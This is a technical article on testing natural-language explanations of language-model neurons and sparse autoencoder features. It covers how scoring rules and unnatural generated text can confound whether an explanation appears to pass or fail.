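# Unnatural Generated Text as a Confound in Tests of Neuron Explanations

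## How generated text is used to test what a neuron responds to

A neuron explanation is a short description, such as "days of the week", of the text that activates one small part of a language model. Researchers have other language models write these explanations, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time, and then need to check which ones are good. One common test is to ask a language model for new sentences that fit the explanation and see whether they activate the neuron. If they do, the explanation gains some support, but a failure is harder to interpret because the problem could be in the explanation or in the sentences. Generated text can differ in wording, length and setting from the text that normally activates the neuron, and the neuron may stay inactive for that reason alone.

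### Neurons and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. A neuron is one position in that list, and its activation on a token is the value at that position. The model that contains the neuron is called the subject model, to distinguish it from the other models in the procedure. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron as firing when its activation is above zero. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes evaluations that use a much higher threshold and count only a top percentile of activations. The same neuron can fire under the first threshold but not the second, so any report that a neuron did not fire has to state the threshold.

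In GPT-family models, a neuron's activation can depend only on the current token and the tokens before it. "Thursday" as the first word of a text is therefore quite a different input from "Thursday" at the end of "the meeting is on Thursday".

Many neurons fire on several unrelated kinds of text, and no short phrase will cover them all. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this property, called polysemanticity, to the way models spread a vast number of concepts over combinations of neurons. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to reproduce the subject model's internal state while keeping only a few of its own units active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) studied SAEs with as many as 131,000 units, of which fewer than 60 were active at once. Each unit, called a feature, stands for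 a direction in the subject model's internal state, and researchers explain and test it as they would a neuron.

A neuron is part of the subject model, whereas a feature comes from a separate round of training, which may have gone badly. This difference matters for testing. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that, with a test built on an explanation, it is hard to tell whether the description is inaccurate or the feature fails to fire on relevant text.

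### From activating examples to an explanation

The standard procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023), in which GPT-4 explained the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model.

They first ran a corpus through the subject model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the corpus was 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data, and that the five excerpts with the highest activation were kept for each neuron. (Class notes by Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), give 50,000 and 20 instead.) Passages of real text on which a neuron fires are called its activating examples. GPT-4 then read the selected excerpts with their activations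 and wrote a short phrase describing what they had in common. To test the phrase, they gave a separate run of GPT-4 only the phrase and some excerpts not used to write it, and had it predict the neuron's activation on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Most of those explanations scored poorly. OpenAI reported a score of at least 0.8 for over 1,000 neurons, which is less than 1% of them. Those scores are old, but the procedure is still in use. *NeuronScope* (2026) and *ADAG* (2026) still give the explaining model a list of excerpts with the firing tokens marked and ask it what makes the neuron fire. *NeuronScope* adds a step that splits one description into several independent conditions, which suits a polysemantic neuron better than a single phrase does. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe a feature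 from its direction alone, without excerpts. They present this as a departure from a field that still relies mainly on observing features from outside.

The explanation depends on which excerpts the explaining model sees. Paulo and colleagues showed their model 40 examples of 32 tokens each. When they used only the examples with the strongest activations, the explanations were concise but missed the rest of what the feature fired on. Some explanations were too broad to be informative when they sampled evenly from strong and weak activations.

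The corpus also matters. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, observe that a corpus without mathematics is unlikely to yield a mathematical explanation. Even when all the text is real, whether a feature fires at all can depend on which text is used. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one large SAE never fired on 10 million tokens of web text cut into 256-token passages. The figure fell to 5% with 1,024-token passages, the length used to train that SAE, and to 1% with a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, even at 256 tokens.

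### Testing on existing text and on new text

The 2023 correlation score tests an explanation on existing text. So do the variants that Paulo and colleagues introduced, which need less compute. In these, a model reads an explanation and a set of corpus passages and picks out the passages on which the feature fires. Both kinds of test measure how well the explanation predicts activations that have already been recorded.

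In a generated-text test, a language model called the generator writes text to fit the explanation, and the tester runs that text through the subject model and looks at the activations. In the same month that Bills and colleagues published their pipeline, Singh and colleagues were using this method. For each candidate explanation, they had GPT-3 write ten related and ten unrelated sentences, then compared the average response to the two sets. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI named a simpler version "generation scoring". In this version, a model writes ten examples from the explanation, and the score depends on how many activate the feature.

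It may seem odd to write new text when corpora run to billions of words. The trouble is that most neurons fire rarely. A random handful of excerpts will probably contain nothing relevant, so testers mix in excerpts on which they already know the neuron fires strongly, and a sample of that kind says very little about relevant text on which the neuron is silent. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show how little with a small calculation. Take a neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is false. The 2023 score used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five at random, and only the random five could contain "2001" and so expose the mistake. If a share *p* of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

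1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*.

If "2001" appears in one excerpt out of a thousand, the test has about a half-percent chance of exposing the false explanation, which will nearly always get a perfect score. A tester who asks a generator for sentences about each year will immediately see that the neuron doesn't respond to half of them.

Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests. Its activating examples may all be harmful requests, but a tester can't tell from them how many other harmful requests the feature misses. Testers can also use new text to target a suspected weakness in an explanation. OpenAI raised its 2023 scores by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples to an explanation and then revise the explanation based on the neuron's activations.

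### Five reasons for silence

One of the cases Huang and colleagues published is a GPT-2 XL neuron with the explanation "days of the week". A language model wrote test sentences containing weekdays. The neuron fired on a sentence about a music class every Wednesday evening, but not on one that reads, as printed, "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery". At least five things could explain why it did not fire on the second sentence.

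- The explanation is wrong. The neuron responds to something else, and its activating examples merely happened to contain weekdays.
- The explanation is too broad, and the neuron responds to weekdays only under some further condition. EleutherAI's illustration is a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Anyone who labels it "the word stop" will get plenty of sentences on which nothing happens. Bills and colleagues already noticed overly broad explanations during the original project, and *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* contains the same complaint about SAE features.
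- The neuron is patchy: it fires on some weekday sentences and misses others just like them, in real text as much as in generated text.
- The generator missed the concept. With "Thursday" in the sentence this is easy to rule out. It is harder where the explanation concerns spelling, the area in which Huang and colleagues found most of their generator's mistakes, although over 95% of its sentences were valid.
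- The concept is there, but the wording, length or setting is unusual. The generator wrote a single, self-contained sentence, while the activating examples were pieces of longer documents. If "Thursday" really was the first word, the neuron had one token to go on. (Huang and colleagues trimmed some examples to fit the page, so other words may have stood in front of it.)

Huang and colleagues found that the weekdays this neuron missed were ones without "on" in front of them. It also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". The explanation was thus too broad because it included all weekdays, and incomplete because it left out these other phrases. The neuron seems to respond more to phrases that begin with "on" than to weekdays, though this doesn't account for the Wednesday that counted as a success, which followed "every".

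Usually nobody examines a failed test closely enough to tell what caused it. EleutherAI reported that for a significant fraction of its explanations, none of the generated sentences made the feature fire. It suggested that the generator might be too weak or that the explanations might leave out context the generator needed, but its figures were not enough to distinguish between these causes.

A confound is something that changes along with the thing under test and could produce the same result by itself. Suppose a neuron fires on the names of weekdays in the corpus but doesn't fire on them in generated sentences. The names are the same in both, but the phrasing, the length and the position of the word differ. A tester who concludes that the weekday explanation is wrong is assuming that none of those differences explain why the neuron failed to fire.

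A confound can also make an explanation look more accurate than it is. If a generator usually writes "on Thursday", the neuron above would seem to respond reliably to weekdays. EleutherAI saw a similar risk in its own example, where a generator might always write "don't stop" and never "won't stop".

### Two ways to read an explanation

If a neuron does not activate on a sentence with an unusual setting, whether that counts against the explanation depends on how the explanation is interpreted. The 2023 literature contains two interpretations.

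Huang and colleagues take the strict one. They treat an explanation *E* as a set of strings, all those that refer to the concept, and write the set as ⟦*E*⟧. To say that *E* explains neuron *a* is then to say that, for every input *q* in the test set,

*a*(*q*) > 0 if and only if *q* ∈ ⟦*E*⟧.

The set of strings that fit an explanation is infinite, so the tester approximates it with a finite list. The formula has no term for where a string came from or how natural it sounds. If the explanation is that a neuron responds to days of the week, the neuron should fire on "Thursday" no matter who wrote the sentence, and the explanation fails if it doesn't. It also counts against the explanation if the neuron fires on only some of the strings or misses oddly worded ones. A failure to fire can be discounted only if the generated sentence did not belong to the set.

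A strict reading depends heavily on deciding what an explanation covers, and explanations in plain English are often too vague to settle this. Huang and colleagues cite "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include the question mark. More than 30% of the 2023 explanations contain the phrase "related to". A tester who reads explanations strictly has to decide what each one covers before running the test, or those decisions will shift to suit the result.

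OpenAI's summary of the 2023 work suggests a weaker reading of these explanations. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on off-distribution text, meaning text unlike the corpus that supplied the activating examples, because they are "simply describing a correlation". On this reading, "days of the week" means only that the neuron's firing tends to coincide with mentions of weekdays in text like GPT-2's training data. If the generated sentence about Thursday is off-distribution, it is an unfair test, and the neuron's failure to fire on it does not count against the explanation.

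The weaker reading, that an explanation covers only text resembling the corpus it came from, fits how explanations are produced, since the explaining model saw only a few excerpts from one corpus. But unless someone specifies beforehand which corpus the explanation covers and what counts as resembling it, any failure can be blamed on the text. The weaker reading also may not save the weekday explanation. Ordinary English often uses weekdays without "on" before them ("last Thursday", "Thursday's game"), and if the neuron doesn't respond to those in the corpus either, the explanation describes even the correlation badly.

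Most explanations do not meet the strict reading. Huang and colleagues found high error rates even among the best-scoring explanations of 2023. But some uses require it. If someone wants to use a feature for harmful requests as an alarm, it must also fire on strangely worded harmful requests, whether or not they resemble the training data.

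## How the scoring rule and the comparison text affect the result

After running generated sentences through the subject model, a tester must turn the activations into a verdict. Researchers use several scoring rules for this, and the same activations can count as a failure under one and a clear pass under another. The rules also differ in how far a few oddly worded sentences can lower the score, so a failure rate means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it.

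In an invented example, a neuron has the explanation "days of the week". The generator writes five sentences about weekdays, and the neuron's highest activations on them are 0, 0, 0, 0.4 and 6. On five neutral sentences, unrelated to weekdays, they are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. The neuron's highest activation anywhere in the corpus is 10.

### Counting the sentences on which the neuron fires

The simplest score is the share of matching sentences on which the neuron fires. If any activation above zero counts as firing, the invented neuron scores 2/5. Huang and colleagues used this threshold. They asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, then asked it to put each one in a coherent sentence, preferably not at the start. When a phrase covered several tokens, they took the highest activation among those tokens.

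The explanation predicts that the neuron will fire on every phrase, so Huang and colleagues call the fraction of phrases on which it does fire "precision". Tian and colleagues call the same quantity "sensitivity". Elsewhere in statistics, sensitivity means recall, so it helps to check how a given paper uses these terms. To measure recall, Huang and colleagues searched a large corpus of real text for passages on which the neuron fires and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the firing words fit the explanation. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

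The test covered 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 in 2023. Mean precision was 0.64, mean recall 0.50 and mean F1 0.56. On average, a neuron did not fire on 36% of the phrases that should have activated it.

The generator's failure to express the concept can explain very little of that 36%, because nearly all the sentences were valid and Huang and colleagues removed the wrong and ambiguous ones by hand. But "valid" means only that the phrase fits the explanation, so a stilted sentence about Thursday is valid. The check therefore doesn't separate neurons that ignore the concept from neurons that ignore it only in stilted sentences.

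In one of their breakdowns, precision was 0.78 for explanations about form, such as spelling, and 0.62 for the rest. Either unnatural surrounding text or vague explanations would produce a gap like this. A neuron that responds to spelling should depend less on the surrounding sentence, but a rule about letters also leaves much less room for a mismatch than an explanation like "related to appreciation" does.

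Under this rule, each phrase that fails to activate the neuron lowers precision by the same amount. If odd wording stops the neuron from activating on a tenth of the phrases that would otherwise have activated it, precision falls by a tenth. Generated text still has an advantage over random excerpts in Huang and colleagues' "year 2000 and 2001" example. If "2001" appears in one excerpt out of a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 random excerpts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a generated set, about half the phrases should contain it, and precision comes out near 0.50.

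*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which presents an agent that proposes and tests explanations, uses a much higher threshold. Its "generative accuracy" counts a sentence only if the sentence's highest activation exceeds half the maximum in the feature's ten strongest corpus examples. For the invented neuron, the threshold is 5 and one sentence exceeds it, so the score is 1/5.

Under this rule, a sentence can fail even if the neuron responds to it. If unusual wording had weakened the response to the last sentence from 6 to 4.9, the score would have dropped to zero, while the share of sentences with a response above zero would have stayed at 2/5. The bar also depends on a single value, the neuron's strongest response in the corpus. If that response had been 13 instead of 10, the bar would have been 6.5 and no sentence would have cleared it. The maximum depends on which corpus the tester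 searched. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that the choice of corpus also determines which features a tester can score.

Han and colleagues used that bar to test explanations in the style of Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts explanations and activation data for features. Generative accuracy ranged from 0.75, for ten features in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, down to 0.09, for ten in layer 23 of Qwen3-4B. At a score of 0.09, 91% of the sentences missed the bar, but many of them may still have activated the feature weakly. Ordinary corpus passages about the right subject might miss the bar too. A tester can check this by applying the same bar to a random sample of real activating examples. If only 30% of those clear it, there is little reason to expect more from generated text.

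### Comparing activations with those on other text

Neither of these shares uses neutral sentences. Other rules compare the two sets to test whether the neuron responds more strongly to the matching text.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write five sentences that should activate a feature and five neutral ones. They took the highest token activation in each sentence and averaged these values within each set. The explanation passes if the mean for the activating set is higher than the mean for the neutral set, by any margin. The invented neuron's explanation passes easily, with means of 1.28 and 0.02, although the neuron did not activate on three of the five weekday sentences and barely activated on a fourth.

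Unnatural text has to do a great deal of damage before this rule produces a failure. If a feature is silent on all the neutral sentences, one firing sentence out of five is enough. Suppose the feature fires on only a fifth of the sentences that the generator writes for its explanation. The chance that at least one of five activates it is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

If a feature fires on 90% of real weekday sentences but only 45% of generated ones, counting firings would halve its score, but the comparison of means would still give a pass about 95% of the time.

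This leniency lets wrong explanations pass more often for neurons than for SAE features. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most text, so a wrong explanation usually gives two means of zero and fails. An ordinary neuron's activations vary a little from one sentence to the next, so one of the two means will be higher by chance, and an unrelated explanation would pass about half the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that explanations written from activating examples pass for 86% of neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, compared with 40% to 56% of features in several SAEs for GPT-2 small and the base version of Llama-3.1 8B. Neurons' higher odds of a chance pass may explain part of that gap. The researchers acknowledge that a pass-or-fail threshold may oversimplify what a feature does.

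Text length also matters when the score uses the highest activation on any token, because a longer text has more chances for a stray activation. If a neuron fires at random on 1% of tokens, it will fire at least once in 14% of 15-token sentences and in 47% of 64-token passages. Matching and neutral texts should therefore be about the same length.

A comparison of ranks avoids the problem that one very strong activation can carry the whole mean. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use one for a score they call Clarity. The tester pairs every generated sentence with every comparison sentence and counts the pairs in which the generated one has the higher activation. With *m* generated sentences, *n* comparison sentences and *W* such pairs,

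Clarity = | 2*W* / (*mn*) − 1 |.

This is the absolute value of the Gini coefficient. It is 1 if the generated sentences always win and 0 if they win half the pairs.

Clarity depends on how ties are counted. In the invented case there are 25 pairs. The two sentences on which the neuron fires win all ten of their pairs. The three silent sentences lose three pairs to the neutral sentence with an activation of 0.1 and tie the other twelve at zero. If a tie counts as half a win, *W* is 16 and Clarity is 0.28. But the formula Puri and colleagues print counts only strict wins, so *W* is 10, the expression inside the absolute value bars is −0.2, and Clarity is 0.20.

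The two conventions for counting ties behave very differently, even though the gap between 0.28 and 0.20 looks minor. Let *p* be the share of generated sentences on which the feature fires and *q* the share of comparison sentences, and suppose the generated sentences on which it fires outrank all comparison sentences. Counting ties as half gives *p* − *q*(1 − *p*), which is close to *p*, the plain firing rate, for a feature that rarely fires. Counting only strict wins gives |2*p* − 1|, so a feature that never fires on the generated text would receive a perfect score.

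Puri and colleagues probably did not compute Clarity by counting only strict wins. They describe a group of SAE features with low Clarity and attribute the low scores to explanations too imprecise to activate the features strongly, whereas strict counting would have given completely silent features a score of 1. Anyone can check this by using their released software to score a feature that is zero on every text. The result should be 0 if ties count as half a win, and 1 if only strict wins count.

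Taking the absolute value can mislead even when ties count as half. Puri and colleagues criticise other tests for missing neurons that encode a concept through low activations, and dropping the sign lets Clarity detect them. But it can also give a high score to a neuron that does not fire on generated text for reasons unrelated to the concept. If a neuron fires on 60% of corpus sentences and on none of the generated ones, its Clarity is 0.6. A tester should check the sign before treating that score as support for the explanation.

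The table below shows how the invented neuron's activations change as the generated sentences get worse. In the middle column, the wording of the strongest sentence is so odd that the neuron's activation on it falls from 6 to 0. In the last column, the neuron doesn't activate on any of the five sentences. The neutral sentences stay the same.

| Scoring rule | Original case | Strongest sentence silent | All five silent |
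|---|---|---|---|
| Share above zero | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0/5 |
| Share above half the corpus maximum | 1/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Comparison of means | 1.28 against 0.02, pass | 0.08 against 0.02, pass | 0 against 0.02, fail |
| Clarity, ties count half | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.20 (sign negative) |
| Clarity, strict wins only | 0.20 (sign negative) | 0.60 (sign negative) | 1.00 (sign negative) |

One odd sentence reduces the score to zero under the half-maximum rule and reduces Clarity to nearly zero when ties count as half, but it does not change the conclusion from comparing the means. With only five sentences, all these figures change in large steps, so a difference of one sentence between two explanations is weak evidence that either is better.

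Most of the lenient rules that might appeal to someone worried about unnatural text are also lenient toward explanations that are too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds to every weekday and its explanation mentions only Thursday. The generator writes about Thursdays, the neuron fires each time, and every rule in the table gives the explanation full or nearly full credit, except in the odd cases under strict counting.

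Oikarinen and colleagues turned this weakness into a check on the scoring rules. They take a correct explanation, remove the concept label from a random half of the texts that carry it, and see whether the score drops. A second check adds labels that don't belong. The difference between means fails these checks, and so do AUC, the share of pairs in which the matching text activates the neuron more, and Clarity, which is a rescaled AUC. F1 passes them. When a concept is rare, removing half the labels barely changes the average activation of the texts still labelled, and the texts that lost their labels are too few to shift the average of the negatives much. But recall falls by half, which lowers F1. A generated-text test can use recall in this way only if the tester also collects real text on which the neuron fires, as Huang and colleagues did.

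### Where the comparison text comes from

The neutral sentences can come from the generator or from a corpus, and each source can distort the result in its own way.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues had the generator write the neutral sentences in the same request as the matching ones. They prompted it for matching sentences that contain the words of the explanation and interpret it literally, and for neutral sentences that are "completely unrelated". Both sets therefore come from the same model in much the same style, so a neuron's response to that style alone does not raise the explanation's score.

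The weakness is that a model asked to avoid a subject may still mention it. Puri and colleagues compare the request to asking a model "not to think about pink elephants", and they use corpus text for this reason. For example, a sentence meant to be neutral might mention an appointment on Friday. If the neuron's activation on that sentence were 7 instead of 0.1, the invented explanation would fail the comparison of means, at 1.28 against 1.40, and its Clarity with half-counted ties would fall from 0.28 to 0.12, even though the neuron responded as the explanation predicts. With only five neutral sentences, a tester can catch this by reading them all.

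Completely unrelated sentences also make the test easy. A neuron that responds to any expression of time would pass as a weekday neuron, because nothing in the neutral set mentions months or hours. Some recent tests on existing text use harder comparisons. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds passages where the feature does not fire but another feature with a similar direction does. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), human judges read an explanation and choose between a text that strongly activates the feature and one that is similar in meaning but does not activate it. To test the weekday explanation this way, a generator could write comparison sentences about months, provided the tester decides beforehand that the explanation excludes months.

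To calculate Clarity, Puri and colleagues compared the generated sentences with real ones from the Pile, a large public text collection. They split the text into single sentences, dropped the shortest and longest, and used the whole test portion, about 5.4 million sentences with an average of 25 tokens. Some of these sentences will mention the concept by chance, but this has little effect on the score. If 1% of them mention weekdays and the neuron responds to them as it does to the generated sentences, Clarity falls by about 1% of its value.

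The larger problem is that the matching sentences are generated while the comparison sentences come from a corpus, so the two sets differ in authorship as well as subject. A neuron that fires on 80% of tidy generated sentences, whatever their subject, and on 1% of corpus sentences could reach a Clarity of about 0.8 for the explanation "days of the week", and the same for "volcanoes". If the neutral sentences were also generated, the neuron would fire on them equally often and Clarity would fall to about zero. The neuron would still score highly under the two rules that only count firings, because they use no neutral text.

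Generated sentences can share a specific structure as well as a general tidiness. Huang and colleagues print 20 sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote for an explanation about words of appreciation and importance. In five of them, something is valuable, crucial, essential or paramount *for* something else. A neuron that responded to that structure would fire on a quarter of the set without responding to appreciation.

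Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a similar flaw in tests on existing text. In one common test, a language model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Neuronpedia's stored passages nearly always have the feature's strongest token in the middle. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the explanation and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked. Over 500 features of GPT-2 small, the rule's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. A high score on this data therefore doesn't require using the explanation. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software, and found no sign that the language models themselves relied on the shortcut, though only a few cases could have revealed it.

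Chen also proves a limit that applies here. If a rule uses only one cue, its balanced accuracy can be at most

½ (1 + *TV*),

where *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how differently the cue is distributed in the positives and the negatives. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never overlap. Treat the neuron as the rule and the style of the text as the cue. Between generated positives and corpus negatives, *TV* may be close to 1, and a neuron that responds only to style could separate the two sets almost perfectly. If both sets have the same style, such a neuron can do no better than a coin toss.

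It is less clear how often real neurons behave like this. When Huang and colleagues paired explanations with randomly chosen neurons, the mean F1 was 0.00, so generated sentences did not activate GPT-2 XL neurons indiscriminately. But they looked only at the tokens of the matching phrase. A rule that takes the highest activation anywhere in the sentence gives a style-sensitive neuron more chances to activate.

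There is better evidence that strange input can make a feature fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 SAE features of Gemma-2 2B for which Neuronpedia had no activating text. For each feature, they tried 150 generated sentences and 1,450 strings of tokens drawn from lists associated with it. They got 576 of the features to fire, 423 of them on a string of two tokens, a start-of-text marker and one other. Generated sentences worked for only 70. They tried many more strings than sentences, which accounts for some of the difference, but hardly any ordinary text looks like a two-token string. A tester who assumes that off-distribution text can only silence a feature will miss false passes caused by strange input that makes it fire.

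Scoring the same matching sentences against both corpus text and generated text takes little extra computation, because the activations on the matching sentences can be reused. If the neuron activates clearly more strongly on them than on corpus text, but not more than on generated text about other subjects, it may be responding to style, or the concept may have leaked into the neutral sentences. Leaks are less likely if the neutral sentences were written for another neuron's explanation, since they have the generator's style but were written without an instruction to avoid the concept being tested, such as weekdays.

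## Checking whether the generated text matches the neuron's real examples

When a generated sentence fails to activate a feature, the scoring rules can't show whether it resembled the text that normally does. Tian and colleagues studied this question for SAE features. They had a model write test texts from a feature's activating examples, without using an explanation, and then had people compare the texts that failed to activate the feature with real ones, without telling them which were which.

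### Generating text without an explanation

They ran 2 million tokens of text through the subject model in passages of 128 tokens. When a feature fired, they extracted the firing token with the ten tokens on each side. For each feature, they kept the ten excerpts with the strongest activations and five others drawn at random, with stronger ones more likely to be chosen.

GPT-4.1-mini read the fifteen excerpts, with the firing tokens marked, and wrote new texts like them. It was prompted to keep whatever the excerpts had in common and to vary only what already varied among them. For example, if some excerpts about watermelons came from recipes and others from news stories, the new texts should have the same mix. Sensitivity is the share of ten such texts on which the feature fires.

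In the usual test, any mistake in the explanation carries over into the generated text. If a neuron activates only on phrases like "on Thursday" but the explanation is "days of the week", the generator will write phrases like "last Thursday". A generator that is given the neuron's real excerpts can copy the "on" as well. Tian and colleagues compare their method to having a perfect explanation, one precise enough to produce only texts like the examples.

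When they also put automatically written explanations into the prompt in preliminary experiments, the generated texts became less likely to activate the feature. They give no figures, but they believe some explanations were too general. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that fits this account. Neuronpedia's explanation of it was about web development instructions, and texts written from that explanation produced no activation. Texts written from a narrower explanation, which named the Dart programming language and some of its objects, activated the feature strongly.

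Leaving out the explanation doesn't fully prevent a wrong one from shaping the text. The generator still has to infer what the excerpts share, and it can get this wrong. If it picks up the weekdays but misses the "on", it will write the same unsuitable sentences as before. This is less likely when the generator is given the excerpts' wording, but a text can still fail because of a wrong inference that isn't recorded in any written explanation.

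Tian and colleagues consider the separation necessary for SAE features but not for neurons. If a neuron fires on some weekdays and misses others, that is how the subject model works, and "days of the week" is a poor description of the neuron. If an SAE feature misses the same weekdays, the cause could be faulty SAE training even though the subject model represents weekdays well, so the tester needs to know whether to rewrite the explanation or distrust the feature. The example-based procedure also works on neurons if the tester sets a firing threshold, but it then measures how inconsistently the neuron fires rather than the quality of an explanation.

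### Recognisable features that often fail to fire

The main experiment used an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features, then removed any that fired too rarely to supply fifteen examples or often stopped firing on the shortened excerpts. This left 2,061, so the results cover the more common and probably simpler features.

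Most of these features had high sensitivity. To find out whether the others were hard to interpret, the researchers also gave each feature the interpretability score from *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of SAE tests. This score comes from a test on existing text, like the tests by Paulo and colleagues. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 had 0.2 or less. Eight did not fire on any of their generated texts, although for three of them this may be because the relevant words came right at the start.

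The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24. This is unsurprising because tests on existing text rarely include relevant passages where the feature does not activate.

With ten texts per feature, some of the 82 low scores could be bad luck. A feature that fires on 80% of suitable texts has about a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten. Its chance of firing on two or fewer is below one in ten thousand, so luck is a poor explanation for the 23 features that scored that low. These figures assume the ten texts are independent, but they all came from a single request and may share a fault, which would make very low scores more common.

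The interpretability scores are noisy too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reran the test five times on a smaller Gemma Scope SAE from the same layer. The score for the whole SAE varied little (mean 0.839, standard deviation 0.004), but averaging over features hides errors on individual ones. When Tian and colleagues looked at features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores, most seemed perfectly interpretable. Scores that were too high could likewise have put some hard-to-interpret features among the 1,347.

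### Asking people to compare the texts

Low sensitivity could mean that the feature activates inconsistently or that the generator wrote poor texts. To distinguish these, Tian and colleagues showed human raters several activating examples of a feature alongside another text. The raters judged whether that text was "indistinguishable" from the examples, "closely related", "weakly related" or "unrelated".

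There were 102 such items, all for features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9. In 62, the further text was a generated text that had failed to activate the feature. In 24, it was another real activating example, and in 16, it was a text generated for some other feature. The raters did not know which kind of text they were looking at.

The raters called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the real texts. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated. They were also paying attention, since they rated every text written for another feature as weakly related or unrelated.

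This is good evidence that the generator rarely missed the concept. Even if a tester discarded every failed text that raters put below "indistinguishable", 49 of the 62 failures would remain. That cutoff would be too strict, because four of the 24 real examples also fell below it.

This comparison is weaker evidence that the generated texts were as good as real ones. With groups this small, a 95% interval for the gap between 79% and 83% runs from 14 points in favour of the generated texts to 22 points against them. The comparison also included no group of successful generated texts. If raters had found successful texts closer to the examples than failed ones, that would have suggested a visible fault in the failed texts.

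One of the three researchers helped with the rating. The rating was blind, but someone who has read hundreds of texts by GPT-4.1-mini may still recognise them, and a researcher on the project has a reason to want them to pass.

### Differences that raters may miss

Raters can only report differences that they notice, and the feature may respond to others. They also work from the same kind of examples as the generator, so they can share its mistakes. A rater who sees excerpts with "on Monday" and "on Friday" may well accept "last Thursday" as another match. If the feature then doesn't activate, that is real evidence about what it responds to, which both the generator and the rater overlooked.

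People also vary widely in how well they spot machine-written text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) tested this with human articles and articles written by GPT-4o. Four annotators with little experience of language models did about as well as chance, labelling 57% of the GPT-4o articles as machine-written but also 53% of the human ones. Five annotators who often used such models for writing were very reliable. Even an experienced reader has much less to go on in an excerpt of twenty-odd tokens than in an article.

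The subject model's activations in this study do differ between human and machine-written text, at least in longer texts. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate the two using unmodified Gemma Scope features from four layers of Gemma-2-2B. On four test sets, the classifier ranked a random machine-written text above a random human one 94% to 97% of the time. Single features can carry some of this information. In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) found a feature in layer 16 of the same model whose strong activations coincide with needlessly complicated writing.

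Text that looks right to a person can still put the subject model in a different internal state than real text does. A watermelon feature may still activate, because the difference may be entirely in other features. Tian and colleagues' prompt for close imitation of real excerpts probably also helped. Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that machine-written text is easy to detect under a default prompt but hard to detect when the prompt changes the style.

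### Why sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider

A second result bears on whether the generator caused the failures. Tian and colleagues repeated the test on 29 Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths (numbers of features). Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, so the share of texts that failed roughly doubled. Sensitivity also fell with width for all seven types of SAE in a separate collection.

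If odd wording spoiled, say, 5% of the generated texts for every feature, it would lower all the averages by about the same amount and produce no trend. Something about the wider SAEs must therefore cause the trend, and the obvious candidate is that their features really are patchier.

But the same odd wording could also lower the scores of narrower features more than those of broad ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that larger SAEs have about as many coarse features as smaller ones, and a greater number of specific ones. Suppose one feature fires on any mention of watermelon and another only on watermelon in a list of ingredients. If the generator writes a slightly odd list, the first feature will fire and the second may not. An SAE with more features of the second kind would then get a lower score on the same text.

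Tian and colleagues reweighted the features so that every SAE had the same mix of common and rare ones, and the trend remained. This is evidence against rarity as the cause, but it doesn't settle the matter, because two features that fire equally often can still differ in how exact the wording has to be to activate them.

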